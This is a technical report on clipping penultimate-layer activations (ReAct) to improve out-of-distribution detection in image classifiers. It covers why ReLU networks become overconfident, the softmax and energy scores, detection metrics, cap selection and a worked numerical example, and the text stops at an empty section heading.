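# Clipping penultimate-layer activations to reduce overconfidence on out-of-distribution inputs

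## Confidence, unfamiliar inputs and the last layers of a classifier

An image classifier is a neural network that assigns each picture to one class from a fixed list. It cannot answer "none of these", so a picture of something outside the list still gets a class, often with high probability. *Natural Adversarial Examples* (Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues, 2019) shows a picture of the photosphere, the glowing surface of the sun, which the standard image network ResNet-50 labelled a jellyfish with 99% confidence. The network had learned the thousand classes of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Those classes include jellyfish but not photosphere.

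Clipping caps the activations in the layer just before the output, so that a few unusually large values can no longer determine the decision on their own. This lowers the network's scores on many unfamiliar pictures more than on familiar ones, which makes the unfamiliar ones easier to detect.

The jellyfish is a hand-picked case. Hendrycks and colleagues went through images from outside the thousand classes, kept those on which a ResNet-50 was highly confident, and selected 2,000 clear ones by hand for a test set called ImageNet-O. File names in the Hugging Face copy appear to record the confidence, such as 0.971 for a picture of false teeth and 0.999 for one of intergalactic space. These images show that a classifier can be confidently wrong, but measuring how often this happens requires test sets that nobody filtered for failure.

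### From a picture to a probability

Clipping affects only the last two steps of the network. *ReAct* (Sun, Guo and Li, 2021), the paper behind the best-known form of clipping, uses a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour pictures in ten classes such as airplane, bird and truck. Most of this network turns a picture x into a vector h(x) of 512 numbers, which are the activations of the units in the penultimate layer. They come from a ReLU, the function max(0, z), so none of them is negative and none has an upper limit.

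The output layer then computes one raw score per class, the logit:

f = Wh + b

W is a table of weights with a row for each class and a column for each unit, and b holds one constant per class. The logit of class i is fᵢ = Wᵢ₁h₁ + Wᵢ₂h₂ + … + bᵢ. Every activation contributes to every logit in proportion to its size, so doubling an activation doubles the amount it adds to or subtracts from each logit.

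Softmax turns the logits into probabilities that sum to one:

pᵢ = exp(fᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(fⱼ)

The largest of these probabilities is the softmax confidence. For the sun picture it was 0.99, and it belonged to jellyfish.

If one logit leads and all the others are equal, a lead of only 6.8 gives 99% confidence with ten classes, and a lead of 11.5 does so with a thousand. Contributions to the lead add up in the output layer, but softmax exponentiates the logits, so each extra unit of lead multiplies the odds by about 2.7. *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016) gives this fast growth as the reason softmax rarely spreads probability evenly, even for noise.

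### Two scores from the same logits

Hendrycks and Gimpel proposed using the softmax confidence itself to recognise unfamiliar inputs: if it is low, distrust the input. In this role the literature calls it MSP, for maximum softmax probability. The main rival is the energy score, which Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, introduced for this purpose:

energy score = log Σⱼ exp(fⱼ)

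Liu and colleagues define the energy with a minus sign and then flip it for detection. In this report, a higher energy score always means a more familiar input. The score is a smooth approximation of the largest logit. It is never below that logit and exceeds it by at most log K, where K is the number of classes.

The two scores differ in one property that matters a lot for clipping. The logits (4, 1, 0) and (10, 7, 6) illustrate the difference, where the second set is the first with 6 added to each number.

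| Logits | Softmax confidence | Energy score |
|---|---|---|
| (4, 1, 0) | 0.936 | 4.07 |
| (10, 7, 6) | 0.936 | 10.07 |

Adding a number a to every logit doesn't change the softmax confidence, because it multiplies every exponential by exp(a) and this factor cancels between the numerator and denominator. The energy score, however, rises by exactly a. Softmax confidence depends only on the differences between logits, while the energy score also depends on their overall level. A change to the activations that lowers all logits equally therefore lowers the energy score without changing the confidence.

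Liu and colleagues express the same relation as an identity in which the logarithm of the softmax confidence equals the largest logit minus the energy score. Familiar inputs tend to have both a larger top logit and a larger energy score, so the subtraction cancels much of the difference between familiar and unfamiliar inputs. In their example, a network trained on CIFAR-10 is given one picture from CIFAR-10 and one from SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers. The confidences are 1.0 and 0.99, too close to tell the pictures apart, while the energy scores are 11.19 and 7.11.

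One pair proves little, and the theory behind the energy score has a weakness. The usual training loss is minus the logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct class, and adding the same constant to every logit leaves this loss unchanged too. Training therefore doesn't directly reward high logits overall. Liu and colleagues argue that it still raises the energy score of familiar inputs, because it pushes up the correct class's logit, which dominates the sum. This seems right as a tendency, but one has to measure how far it holds for a given network and whether unfamiliar inputs stay lower.

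### Familiar inputs, and two kinds of unfamiliar ones

In-distribution (ID) data come from the distribution on which the classifier was trained, and out-of-distribution (OOD) data come from some other distribution. In the experiments on clipping, OOD inputs nearly always belong to classes that were not in the training data. *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023), a widely used benchmark, separates ID from OOD by class label, so a blurry photograph of a dog still counts as ID for a classifier trained to recognize dogs, however unlike the training pictures it looks.

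OOD data vary widely in difficulty, so Zhang and colleagues split them into two groups based on what the images show. For a CIFAR-10 classifier, the near-OOD sets are CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet, which also show single objects but from other classes, such as bottles and apples. The far-OOD sets contain handwritten digits (MNIST), house numbers (SVHN), textures and scenery.

This no longer works with ImageNet, because its thousand classes are so varied that it isn't obvious what counts as close to them. Zhang and colleagues instead grouped the OOD sets by how well existing detectors performed on them. The near group contains SSB-hard and NINCO, two sets built from classes outside ImageNet's thousand. The far group contains iNaturalist (photographs of plants and animals), Textures and OpenImage-O, a varied set of web photographs. So "near-OOD" on ImageNet partly means "hard for the detectors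 of 2023", and explaining a detector's poor result there by the nearness of the data would be circular. *Ranked Activation Shift for Post-Hoc Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Guglielmo and Masana, 2026) still tests on the same groups.

### Turning a score into a detector

A detector accepts an input as familiar if the input's score reaches a chosen threshold and flags it as OOD otherwise. In practice, people set the threshold using only ID data, typically so that the detector accepts 95% of ID inputs, because they don't know in advance which OOD inputs it will receive.

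To illustrate the two standard metrics, suppose five ID inputs have energy scores of 12, 11, 10, 8 and 5, and five OOD inputs have scores of 9, 7, 6, 4 and 3.

FPR95 is the share of OOD inputs accepted when the threshold accepts 95% of the ID inputs, so lower is better. With only five ID inputs, the threshold has to accept all five to reach 95%, which means dropping to 5. Three of the five OOD inputs (9, 7 and 6) are then accepted, so FPR95 is 60%.

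AUROC, which needs no threshold, is the probability that a random ID input scores above a random OOD input. Here there are 5 × 5 = 25 pairs. The ID inputs at 12, 11 and 10 each beat all five OOD inputs, the one at 8 beats four, and the one at 5 beats two. The AUROC is therefore 21/25, or 84%, compared with an expected 50% for random scoring.

FPR95 depends on the lower tail of the ID scores, whereas AUROC averages over all pairs of ID and OOD scores. If the weakest ID score rises from 5 to 7.5 and the other scores stay the same, the threshold moves up to 7.5 and only the OOD input at 9 still passes. FPR95 then falls from 60% to 20%, while AUROC rises only from 84% to 92%.

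FPR95 and AUROC can rank two scores differently. When Liu and colleagues replaced softmax confidence with the energy score on a CIFAR-10 network, FPR95 against SVHN improved from 48.5% to 35.6%, but AUROC fell from 91.9% to 91.0%. Averaged over their six OOD sets, both metrics improved, FPR95 from 51.0% to 33.0% and AUROC by one point.

Published FPR95 figures depend on which class is treated as positive, but AUROC figures do not. Zhang and colleagues treat OOD inputs as positive, so their FPR95 is the share of familiar inputs flagged as OOD when the detector catches 95% of the OOD inputs. In the ten-input example, it would be 40% instead of 60%.

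The other caution is that neither metric depends on how rare OOD inputs are, though this rarity affects how useful an alarm is. Hendrycks and Gimpel warn that AUROC is not ideal when one group greatly outnumbers the other. Suppose 100 of 10,000 inputs are OOD and the detector has the 33% average FPR95 that Liu and colleagues report. It flags 67 of the OOD inputs and 5% of the 9,900 familiar ones, or 495, so nearly nine in ten of its alarms are false.

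### Three aims that the literature mixes

"Reducing overconfidence" can mean at least three different things, and a method can succeed at one of them while doing nothing for the others.

*Lower confidence on OOD inputs* is measured by averaging a classifier's confidence over a set of unfamiliar inputs. *Optimal Transport-Induced Samples against Out-of-Distribution Overconfidence* (Tang, Du and colleagues, 2026) reports that a standard CIFAR-10 classifier averages 98.0% confidence on CIFAR-10's own test images, 86.0% on CIFAR-100 and 84.2% on SVHN. A network that gave all ten classes equal probability would have 10% confidence. Unlike ImageNet-O, these test sets were not filtered to keep images on which a classifier fails, so the problem is not confined to unusual cases like the jellyfish.

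Separating OOD from ID inputs depends only on the order of their scores, which is what FPR95 and AUROC measure. Halving every score leaves both metrics unchanged. A classifier can therefore be overconfident on OOD inputs and still separate them well. When Hendrycks and Gimpel fed random Gaussian noise to a classifier of handwritten digits, its mean confidence was 91%, far too high for images that contain no digit. But real digits tended to score higher still, and AUROC was 90%. With uniform noise, mean confidence was 83% and AUROC was 99%. *Understanding Softmax Confidence and Uncertainty* (2021) finds that softmax confidence is a poor direct measure of uncertainty but still scores between 75% and 99% as an OOD detector across datasets and architectures. Conversely, a ten-class network that gave 10% confidence to every input would not be overconfident on OOD inputs, but its scores could not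 distinguish them from ID inputs.

*Calibration on ID inputs.* A classifier is calibrated if, among the familiar pictures to which it gives 90% confidence, it gets 90% right. Measuring this requires no OOD data. *ShiftGuard* (2026) gives a typical case, a ten-class image classifier with a mean confidence of 98.1% and an accuracy of 92.4% on 1,000 familiar images. The CIFAR-10 classifier of Tang and colleagues is also overconfident, but less so, with 98.0% confidence and 94.2% accuracy. Correcting either gap would not settle how the network responds to an OOD input, such as a picture of a house number.

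Papers commonly shift from one aim to the other, often within a page. *Learning Confidence for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Neural Networks* (2018) starts from the poor calibration of modern classifiers and moves on to separating ID from OOD inputs. Sun and colleagues present ReAct as a technique for reducing overconfidence on OOD data, but they mainly report FPR95 and AUROC. Their default score is the energy score, which is not a confidence and, as the shifted logits showed, can fall while the confidence stays the same.

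Most later work on clipping also measures how well a method separates ID from OOD inputs. Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Optimal Feature-Shaping Methods for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, make this separation the formal objective for every method that alters the penultimate activations before scoring, with AUROC as an example measure. They also note that multiplying all activations by a large factor widens the expected gap between ID and OOD logits without making the two groups easier to tell apart, so the gap alone is a poor target. Guglielmo and Masana compare ReAct with competing methods by AUROC and FPR95.

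Tang and colleagues object that this kind of detection only filters out confident mistakes and leaves the network as prone to them as before. How much that matters depends on how the output is used. If a system discards every flagged input or passes it to a person, nobody acts on the network's confidence, and separation is the right thing to measure. If the probability is used in a later calculation, such as a diagnosis that weighs several sources of evidence, a good FPR95 is not enough, because the network may still assign 99% confidence to the OOD inputs that the threshold misses.

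## Why ReLU classifiers become confident on unfamiliar inputs

A network with one input and two hidden units can show how a classifier assigns a probability near 1 to a class for an input unlike any in its training data. The input is a number x, the hidden units are h₁ = max(0, x) and h₂ = max(0, −x), and the logits are 2h₁ for class 1 and 2h₂ for class 2. The training examples of class 1 cluster around x = 1, and those of class 2 cluster around x = −1.

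For positive x the unit h₂ is zero, so the logits are (2x, 0) and the confidence in class 1 is 1/(1 + exp(−2x)).

| x | h₁ | Logits | Confidence in class 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | (0, 0) | 0.5 |
| 1 | 1 | (2, 0) | 0.881 |
| 5 | 5 | (10, 0) | 0.99995 |

The network's confidence is much higher at x = 5, where there is almost no training data, than at x = 1, in the middle of the training data. The activation h₁ grows with x, which increases class 1's logit margin.

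The network's answer at x = 5 is correct if the two classes follow normal distributions with means 1 and −1 and variance 1, and the input belongs to one of them. The true log-odds between the classes are then exactly 2x, which is what the network computes. An input at 5 is four standard deviations from the mean of class 1 and six from the mean of class 2, so it almost certainly belongs to class 1. Softmax only compares the two classes with each other, so its output doesn't reflect how unlikely x = 5 is under both.

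### One affine map per region

Real networks have millions of weights, but far from the data they behave much like the toy example. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) prove this in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, using the fact that a ReLU network divides its input space into regions and computes an affine function on each.

Each ReLU unit either passes its value on unchanged or outputs zero. Pick an input x and note which units are on. For every other input with the same on/off pattern, the ReLUs do nothing more than multiply by a fixed set of ones and zeros. With one hidden layer the logits are

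f(x) = W₂S(W₁x + b₁) + b₂

where S is a diagonal matrix with a 1 for each unit that is on and a 0 for each that is off. Multiplying this out gives f(x) = Vx + a, with V = W₂SW₁ and a = W₂Sb₁ + b₂. Such a function, a matrix times the input plus a constant, is called affine. Further layers add more factors to V and more terms to a, but the result is still affine.

A network with N hidden units has at most 2ᴺ on/off patterns, so the input space splits into finitely many regions, and the network is a single affine map on each. Once the pattern of the earlier layers is fixed, a linear inequality in x determines whether a unit is on. Each region is therefore an intersection of half-spaces, called a polytope. It is convex, so the straight line between any two of its points stays inside it. The toy network has two regions, the positive numbers with V = (2, 0) and the negative numbers with V = (0,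 −2).

Hein and colleagues point out that this description fits convolutions, skip connections, average pooling, max pooling and leaky ReLU, which shrinks negative values instead of setting them to zero. It also fits batch normalisation after training, when the shift and scale are fixed. The description therefore covers the standard ResNets in the clipping experiments.

### Confidence along a ray

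Theorem 3.1 of Hein and colleagues applies when no region's matrix V, which has one row per class, contains two identical rows. Under this condition, for almost every input x, there is a class k whose softmax probability at αx tends to 1 as the factor α grows. For an image, αx is the result of multiplying every pixel value by α. "Almost every" means that the exceptions have zero volume, just as a line in a plane has zero area.

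The proof first shows that the ray from the origin through x eventually stays in one region. Each region is convex, so if it contains two points on the ray, it also contains the segment between them. The ray therefore cannot leave a region and return to it. Since there are finitely many regions, the ray must enter a last one and remain there.

In that last region the logits are affine. Write vₖ for the row of V that belongs to class k. The lead of class k over class j at the point αx is

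α(vₖ − vⱼ)·x + (aₖ − aⱼ)

Let k be the class with the largest vₖ·x. Because the rows differ, ties for the largest value occur only on a set of zero volume. Without a tie, the lead of class k's logit over every other class's logit grows linearly with α, since the constants stay fixed. The confidence in class k is 1/(1 + Σ exp(−lead)), summed over the other classes. Every term of that sum shrinks to zero as α grows, so the confidence approaches 1.

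Hein and colleagues call the condition on the rows very weak and can hardly imagine a normally trained network violating it unless its output is constant. This seems right for ordinary ReLU networks. The proof needs less than the theorem assumes, since it only has to rule out ties for the highest class score in regions that extend to infinity. The result depends on the architecture, though. The same paper proves that radial basis function networks, whose units respond only near stored points, assign nearly equal probabilities to all classes far from those points.

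Temperature scaling, a common correction for overconfidence, divides all logits by a constant T before softmax. This also divides the lead by T, but a lead that grows without limit will still do so. With T = 10, the toy network's confidence at x = 5 drops from 0.99995 to 0.731, but at x = 50 it is back at 0.99995. Hein and colleagues conclude that post-processing the softmax scores cannot remove the problem, and that a reject option, which lets the classifier decline to answer, will not filter out these inputs either.

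Their theorem doesn't determine how the energy score changes, because it concerns only the differences between logits. In the toy network the energy score also rises, from 2.13 at x = 1 to 10.00 at x = 5, so the remote input looks more familiar. Subtracting 3h₁ + 3h₂ from both logits leaves every confidence unchanged, but the energy score now falls from −0.87 at x = 1 to −5.00 at x = 5, correctly marking x = 5 as the less familiar input. Whether a trained network's energy score rises or falls in a given direction has to be tested empirically.

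The theorem also doesn't cover GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU that many newer networks use. *Exactness at Inference* (Rocha, Dutra and colleagues, 2026) reports a GELU network that diverges on both sides of the data, even though a single GELU unit is almost linear for large positive inputs and almost zero for large negative ones. This may happen in the same way as in the toy network, where h₁ and h₂ are each flat on one side but face in opposite directions. The paper measured how the network extrapolates, so the result is only indirect evidence about class confidence.

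### A single extreme value

In practice, a single wrong value, such as a blood pressure entered with an extra zero, is much more common than a whole input multiplied by α. *Know Your Limits* (Ulmer and Cinà, 2020) extends the argument to this case.

Scaling only the input variable d also moves the input along a straight line, so the input again eventually stays in one region. There the logit of class k changes with slope vₖ_d, the entry of V in row k and column d. Ulmer and Cinà show that if V has no zero entries, the class probabilities converge and stop responding to small changes in the input. If all entries of column d also differ, the probability of one class approaches 1. If two classes share the steepest slope, the difference between their logits stays constant, so neither probability approaches 1.

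Ulmer and Cinà also extend the first of these results to groups of networks. A popular way to estimate uncertainty is to train several networks, called an ensemble, and measure how much they disagree. Monte Carlo dropout instead runs one network repeatedly with random units switched off. They prove that four standard measures of uncertainty computed from such groups converge to fixed values as the input variable grows: the softmax confidence, the variance of the class probabilities, the entropy of the averaged prediction, and the mutual information between prediction and weights.

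A fixed value need not be a confident one. If two networks are each certain of a different class, their average is 50% for both, which is the right response to an input of neither class. The theorem only rules out uncertainty that keeps rising with distance. Ulmer and Cinà tested several models on a synthetic dataset of two interlocking crescents. They found large, open-ended areas of constant certainty for a single network, dropout and an ordinary ensemble. Such areas were less common for an ensemble whose training encourages its members to differ. The assumption about zero entries failed for about 6.3% of the plotted points.

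Grefsrud, Buanes and Blaser (2025) report a compatible experimental result in *Calibrated and uncertain?*. They tested four deep-learning methods, including an ensemble and Monte Carlo dropout, on synthetic two-class data. All four were reasonably well calibrated on the test sets, but none gave uncertainties that consistently reflected the lack of evidence at OOD points. The study covers only three small data sets, and they warn against generalising from it. They also show why good calibration doesn't help here by comparing two estimators. After one observation of a class, an estimator that simply matches observed frequencies gives that class a probability of 100%, while one that starts from an even prior gives it two thirds. The two agree when there is plenty of data, but when there is little or none, a preference for "don't know" has to come from something other than the data.

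In *Mitigating Overconfidence in Out-of-Distribution Detection by Capturing Extreme Activations*, Azizmalayeri, Abu-Hanna and Cinà (2024) prove the result most relevant to clipping. For any network with a linear output layer, if confidence tends to 1 as one input variable grows, at least one penultimate activation must grow without limit. This is because the difference between two logits is a weighted sum of activations plus a constant, and with fixed weights it can become arbitrarily large only if some activation does. However, an activation can grow without limit and not push confidence to 1, since it may raise all logits equally.

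Azizmalayeri and colleagues used this kind of input in their main tests. They took five tabular datasets, including the hospital records eICU and MIMIC-IV, and multiplied one variable at a time by a fixed factor. They used factors of 10, 100 and 1,000 for three of the datasets. For the other two, which describe dry beans and wines, factors of 2 to 4 were enough to produce overconfidence. They caution that the problem may not appear with other architectures or real-world OOD data, and cite earlier experiments in which transformers for tabular data were less affected.

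### How far away is far?

Theorem 3.1 guarantees that a suitable scaling factor α exists but doesn't give its size, so Hein and colleagues measured it. They drew 10,000 images of uniform random noise and looked for the smallest α, starting from 1, at which a normally trained network reached 99.9% confidence.

| Training data | Median factor α | Images still above 95% confidence after the pixels return to the valid range |
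|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1.5 | 98.7% |
| SVHN | 28.1 | 99.9% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8.1 | 99.9% |
| CIFAR-100 | 9.9 | 99.8% |

These factors are small, even though the theorem concerns the limit as the scaling factor goes to infinity. But most of the scaled images are not valid pictures, because pixel values must lie between 0 and 1 and scaling pushes most of them past 1. Hein and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem therefore does not directly apply to images. When they set every value above 1 back to 1, nearly all the images kept a confidence above 95% (last column). At a factor of 8.1, this sets about 88% of the values in a noise image to exactly 1, so the CIFAR-10 network was highly confident about pictures that are almost entirely white.

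Confident mistakes also occur without scaling. On smoothed noise with pixel values in the valid range, the CIFAR-10 network of Hein and colleagues had a mean confidence of 82.5%, compared with 94.9% on its own test images. Their MNIST network averaged 46.3% on the noise. They then altered each noise image to maximize the network's confidence, changing no pixel value by more than 0.3. The altered images still looked like noise, but mean confidence rose to 100% for both networks.

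The theorem proves that confident regions exist far outside the pixel range of ordinary pictures, and these experiments find others inside that range, where the theorem gives no guarantee. A photograph of a house number has pixel values between 0 and 1, just like a picture of a truck, so finding out whether it produces unusually large activations requires measuring them in the network.

### Activations in a ResNet-50

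Sun and colleagues ran photographs from ImageNet and iNaturalist through a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, and computed the mean and standard deviation of each penultimate-layer unit's activation over each set.

On ImageNet, the mean activation is nearly the same for all units, and so is the standard deviation. On iNaturalist, the means differ widely between units, and some are far above the usual level. Sun and colleagues plotted the distribution of unit means for three further OOD datasets, two of scenery and one of textures, and found the same upward skew in each, with more units far above the median than far below it. Gaussian noise also produces overly high activations.

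Such peaks can produce confidence the same way h₁ did in the toy example. If a unit's weight for "jellyfish" exceeds its weight for every other class by 0.5, an activation of 10 adds 5 to the jellyfish logit's lead over each of the others.

The pattern appears mainly near the end of the network. A ResNet-50 has four groups of layers, and Sun and colleagues found that ID and OOD activations look much more alike after the earlier groups than after the last. They attribute this to early layers responding to simple features such as edges, which any photograph contains, while only the late layers respond to what the photograph shows.

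### Does batch normalisation cause the peaks?

Sun and colleagues propose a cause. Batch normalisation, or BatchNorm, is a standard step inside networks like ResNet-50 that keeps the values in each layer on a common scale. For a unit's value z it computes

γ(z − mean)/√(variance + ε) + β

where the network learns γ and β, and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. During training the mean and variance come from the current batch of images. Afterwards the network uses running estimates from the training data for every input, OOD inputs included.

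These estimates may not fit OOD data. Suppose a unit's value has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.5 on familiar images, and a mean of 3 on some OOD set. With γ = 1 and β = 0, the unit's normalized value is 0 for a typical familiar image and 4 for a typical OOD image.

To test this idea, Sun and colleagues re-estimated the mean and variance on batches of OOD images and used them for the OOD inputs. The peaks disappeared, and the unit means became nearly constant, as they are on ImageNet. With the energy score, the average detection AUROC over the four OOD sets rose from 86.2% to 97.1%. Sun and colleagues conclude that mismatched statistics are one of the fundamental causes of overconfidence on OOD data.

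The experiment supports a weaker conclusion than that, because subtracting a unit's mean over a set of images removes differences between units whatever their cause. The procedure itself therefore largely produces the flat unit means. In the numerical example, the typical OOD image would move from 4 to 0 even if the original value of 3 came from a fault in an earlier layer. The gain in AUROC is also hard to interpret, because the procedure treats OOD and ID images differently. It therefore depends on already knowing which images are OOD, which a detector is supposed to determine. Sun and colleagues themselves present the procedure as an unrealistic ideal, since nobody has a batch of known OOD images when a single input arrives.

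Networks without BatchNorm provide a better test of this explanation. GroupNorm normalises each image using statistics from that image alone, and WeightNorm rescales the weights instead of the activations. Neither applies stored activation statistics from the training set to a new input, so this mismatch cannot occur with either method. Sun and colleagues still report distinctive OOD patterns in both kinds of network, with activations again varying more between units than they do on ImageNet.

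Detection results also suggest that BatchNorm is not the main cause. With the energy score and no clipping, average FPR95 is 50.3% for the WeightNorm network, 58.4% for the ResNet-50 with BatchNorm and 66.3% for the GroupNorm network. If mismatched statistics were the main obstacle, both alternatives should do better than BatchNorm, but only WeightNorm does. The networks may differ in other respects, so this is weak evidence on its own, but together with the activation patterns it indicates that BatchNorm is at most a contributing cause.

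The GroupNorm result also shows that the activation peaks can occur when the assumptions of Theorem 3.1 don't hold. GroupNorm divides by a statistic of the image itself. This operation is not affine, and it largely cancels the effect of multiplying the whole image by α. A GroupNorm network therefore doesn't meet the theorem's assumptions, yet its activations on ordinary OOD photographs are still irregular. Sun and colleagues cite Hein and colleagues for the result that activations can become arbitrarily high far from the training data. That is a fair reading of the theory for ReLU networks, but it doesn't explain the activations on ordinary photographs, such as those of plants.

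For networks without BatchNorm, Sun and colleagues say only that training adapts a network to in-distribution data, which leads to abnormal activations on other data. They don't explain the upward skew, but treat it as an observed fact and base their analysis of clipping on it.

The variety of the image sets may be part of the explanation. Each unit responds strongly to some of ImageNet's thousand classes and weakly to others, so averaging over all of them evens out the units' mean activations. The iNaturalist classes that Sun and colleagues selected are all plants, and their scenery sets are mostly landscapes, so the same units may respond strongly to many of the images. Because ReLU activations cannot fall below zero but have no upper limit, a wider spread of unit means would tend to be skewed upwards. If so, a narrow group of familiar images, such as ImageNet's dogs alone, should also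 produce uneven means. Testing this would help show whether the unevenness comes from the images being unfamiliar or from the set being narrow. A full explanation would also have to account for the data on which OOD activations are no larger than ID ones.

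## How clipping works, step by step

ReAct, short for "rectified activations", limits the large activations on unfamiliar pictures, whatever their cause. It is applied to an already trained network, leaves the weights unchanged, and adds one number, the cap c.

### The procedure

Three steps happen once, before the detector goes into use:

1. Run ID images through the network and record the activations of the penultimate layer.
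2. Pick a percentile p and set c to the value that p per cent of these activations stay below.
3. Compute an OOD score for ID images with clipping switched on, and set the detector's threshold so that 95% of them pass.

Four more steps follow for each new input x:

4. Compute the penultimate activations h(x) as usual.
5. Replace each activation hⱼ by min(hⱼ, c).
6. Compute the logits from the clipped activations, using the same W and b as before.
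7. Compute the OOD score from these logits and compare it with the threshold.

Step 3 has to use clipped scores because clipping also changes the scores of familiar images. A threshold set using the unclipped network's scores would no longer accept 95% of them.

If the cap c is very large, no activation exceeds it and clipping changes nothing. If c = 0, every activation becomes zero and the logits equal b for every input, so the score is the same for every picture. A useful cap lies somewhere in between.

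The same cap, c, applies to every unit, so a unit that regularly reaches 2 on pictures of the class that activates it most is clipped at the same value as a unit that never exceeds 0.5. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier (2025) point out in *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* that the rule also does not adjust for the class or the architecture.

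The last step of clipping produces logits, so any score computed from logits can follow it. DEEL's *ReAct method*, a documentation page for an OOD-detection library, presents ReAct as a way to reuse existing logit-based detectors. ReAct is usually combined with the energy score. *Anti-coherence Regularized Absolute Scaling for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) still describes the default setup used by Sun and colleagues, which caps activations at a percentile of the training activations and then computes the energy score.

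### Choosing the cap

A good cap reduces OOD activations and leaves ID ones unchanged, but ID data alone aren't enough to find it. Sun and colleagues therefore validated on artificial OOD images, with each pixel value drawn at random from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. They tried seven percentiles and chose p = 90, which gave the best FPR95. For their ResNet-50, this gives c = 1.00.

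Their reason for trusting noise as a stand-in for photographs is that it produces similarly skewed and irregular activations. They also measured every candidate percentile on their four real OOD sets, with the energy score:

| Percentile p | Cap c | Average FPR95 | Average AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| No clipping | none | 58.41% | 86.17% |
| 99 | 2.25 | 44.57% | 90.45% |
| 95 | 1.50 | 35.39% | 92.39% |
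| 90 | 1.00 | 31.43% | 92.95% |
| 85 | 0.84 | 34.08% | 92.05% |
| 80 | 0.72 | 41.51% | 89.54% |
| 65 | 0.50 | 74.62% | 74.14% |
| 10 | 0.06 | 74.70% | 57.55% |

Clipping only the top 1% of activations lowers FPR95 by nearly 14 points, so much of the harm comes from a small number of very large values. Detection keeps improving as p is lowered to 90, then gets worse. At p = 65, the cap removes part of the signal that distinguishes familiar pictures, and the detector does worse than it does without clipping. Clipping improves detection for any p from 80 to 99, though the size of the gain varies. At p = 90, the network loses a little over one point of accuracy on ImageNet.

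The noise images led to the same percentile that worked best on the real OOD sets. This is encouraging, but the result comes from one network and one group of test sets, so noise may not lead to a good choice elsewhere. Sun and colleagues also used the 90th percentile for their CIFAR networks. Later comparisons often tune clipping under more favorable conditions. For example, Guglielmo and Masana tuned the hyperparameters of ReAct and its competitors on a held-out OOD dataset and reported each method at its best setting. Such results show what clipping can achieve when suitable OOD examples are already available.

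### A worked example

This example uses a network with four penultimate units and two classes. The output weights are (2, 2, 1, 0) for class 1 and (0, 0, 2, 1) for class 2, with no bias. The cap on each activation is c = 1.

| Input | Activations | Logits | Softmax confidence | Energy score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ID, with or without clipping | (0.9, 0.8, 0.1, 0.2) | (3.5, 0.4) | 0.957 | 3.54 |
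| OOD, before clipping | (0.2, 0.1, 4.0, 0.3) | (4.6, 8.3) | 0.976 | 8.32 |
| OOD, after clipping | (0.2, 0.1, 1.0, 0.3) | (1.6, 2.3) | 0.668 | 2.70 |

The ID input has moderate activations on the two units that support class 1. None of its activations exceeds the cap, so clipping doesn't affect it. The OOD input has one very large activation, on the third unit, and its other activations are small. The third unit has a weight of 1 for class 1 and 2 for class 2, so an activation of 4.0 adds 4 to the class 1 logit and 8 to the class 2 logit. Before clipping, both scores rank the OOD input as more familiar than the ID input.

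Clipping reduces the OOD input's third activation to 1.0, so it now contributes 2 and 1 to the two logits. Class 2's lead shrinks from 3.7 to 0.7, which lowers the confidence. Both logits also fall, which lowers the energy score even further. With any energy threshold between 2.70 and 3.54, the detector now accepts the ID input and flags the OOD input. The model still predicts class 2 for the OOD input.

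The example is designed so that clipping works. It assumes that the ID input's activation stays below the cap, that the OOD input's activation exceeds it, and that the unit has positive weights. We need both theory and measurement to determine how closely real networks resemble this example.

### A model of the activations

Sun and colleagues explain theoretically why clipping should reduce OOD activations more than ID ones. Clipping reduces an activation z by z − c if it exceeds the cap c, and otherwise leaves it unchanged. The average reduction therefore depends on how often activations exceed the cap and by how much.

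For ID data they assume that every unit's activation follows the same rectified Gaussian distribution: draw a number from a normal distribution with centre μ and spread σ, and replace it by zero if it is negative. The mean reduction is then

E[z − min(z, c)] = σφ((c − μ)/σ) − (c − μ)[1 − Φ((c − μ)/σ)]

where φ is the height of the standard normal curve and Φ is the area to its left.

OOD data get a distribution with a longer upper tail. Each OOD dataset first determines a typical level for each unit, and the activation then varies around that level. Because measured unit means are skewed upwards, Sun and colleagues describe the overall result with an epsilon-skew-normal distribution. This consists of two halves of bell curves joined at the peak μ, with width σ(1 + ε) on the left and σ(1 − ε) on the right. A negative ε makes the right side wider. Setting negative values to zero again mimics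 the ReLU. The mean reduction becomes

E[z − min(z, c)] = (1 − ε)²σφ(u) − (1 − ε)(c − μ)[1 − Φ(u)], with u = (c − μ)/((1 − ε)σ)

and for ε = 0 this is the ID formula. With μ = 0.5 and c = 1, the values that Sun and colleagues use for their own illustration, it gives the following reductions:

| Spread σ | Skew ε | Mean reduction |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.042 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.198 |
| 1 | −0.4 | 0.481 |

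Doubling the spread multiplies the mean reduction by almost five, and adding the skew more than doubles it again. Sun and colleagues conclude that clipping affects irregular, positively skewed activations more strongly, and they had observed both features on OOD data.

In this distribution, μ is the peak, not the mean, so a negative ε raises the mean as well as skewing the distribution. With ε = −0.4 and σ = 1, the mean before the ReLU is 1.14 instead of 0.5. If the activations instead followed a normal distribution with that mean and the same standard deviation, clipping would remove 0.486 on average, slightly more than it removes from the skewed one. So in this example, clipping reduces OOD activations more because they are larger on average and more spread out, and the asymmetry itself adds nothing. The argument should therefore fail on data where OOD activations are not larger than ID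 ones, however skewed they are.

The rectified Gaussian that the model assumes for ID activations doesn't fit the network very well either. Two percentiles determine the whole curve, and the ResNet-50's measured 65th and 90th percentiles, 0.50 and 1.00, would put the 99th at about 1.58. The measured 99th percentile is 2.25. ID activations therefore also have a long upper tail, and clipping reduces them more than a Gaussian with these percentiles would suggest. Clipping still reduces OOD activations more, but the difference is smaller than the formula implies.

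### From activations to scores

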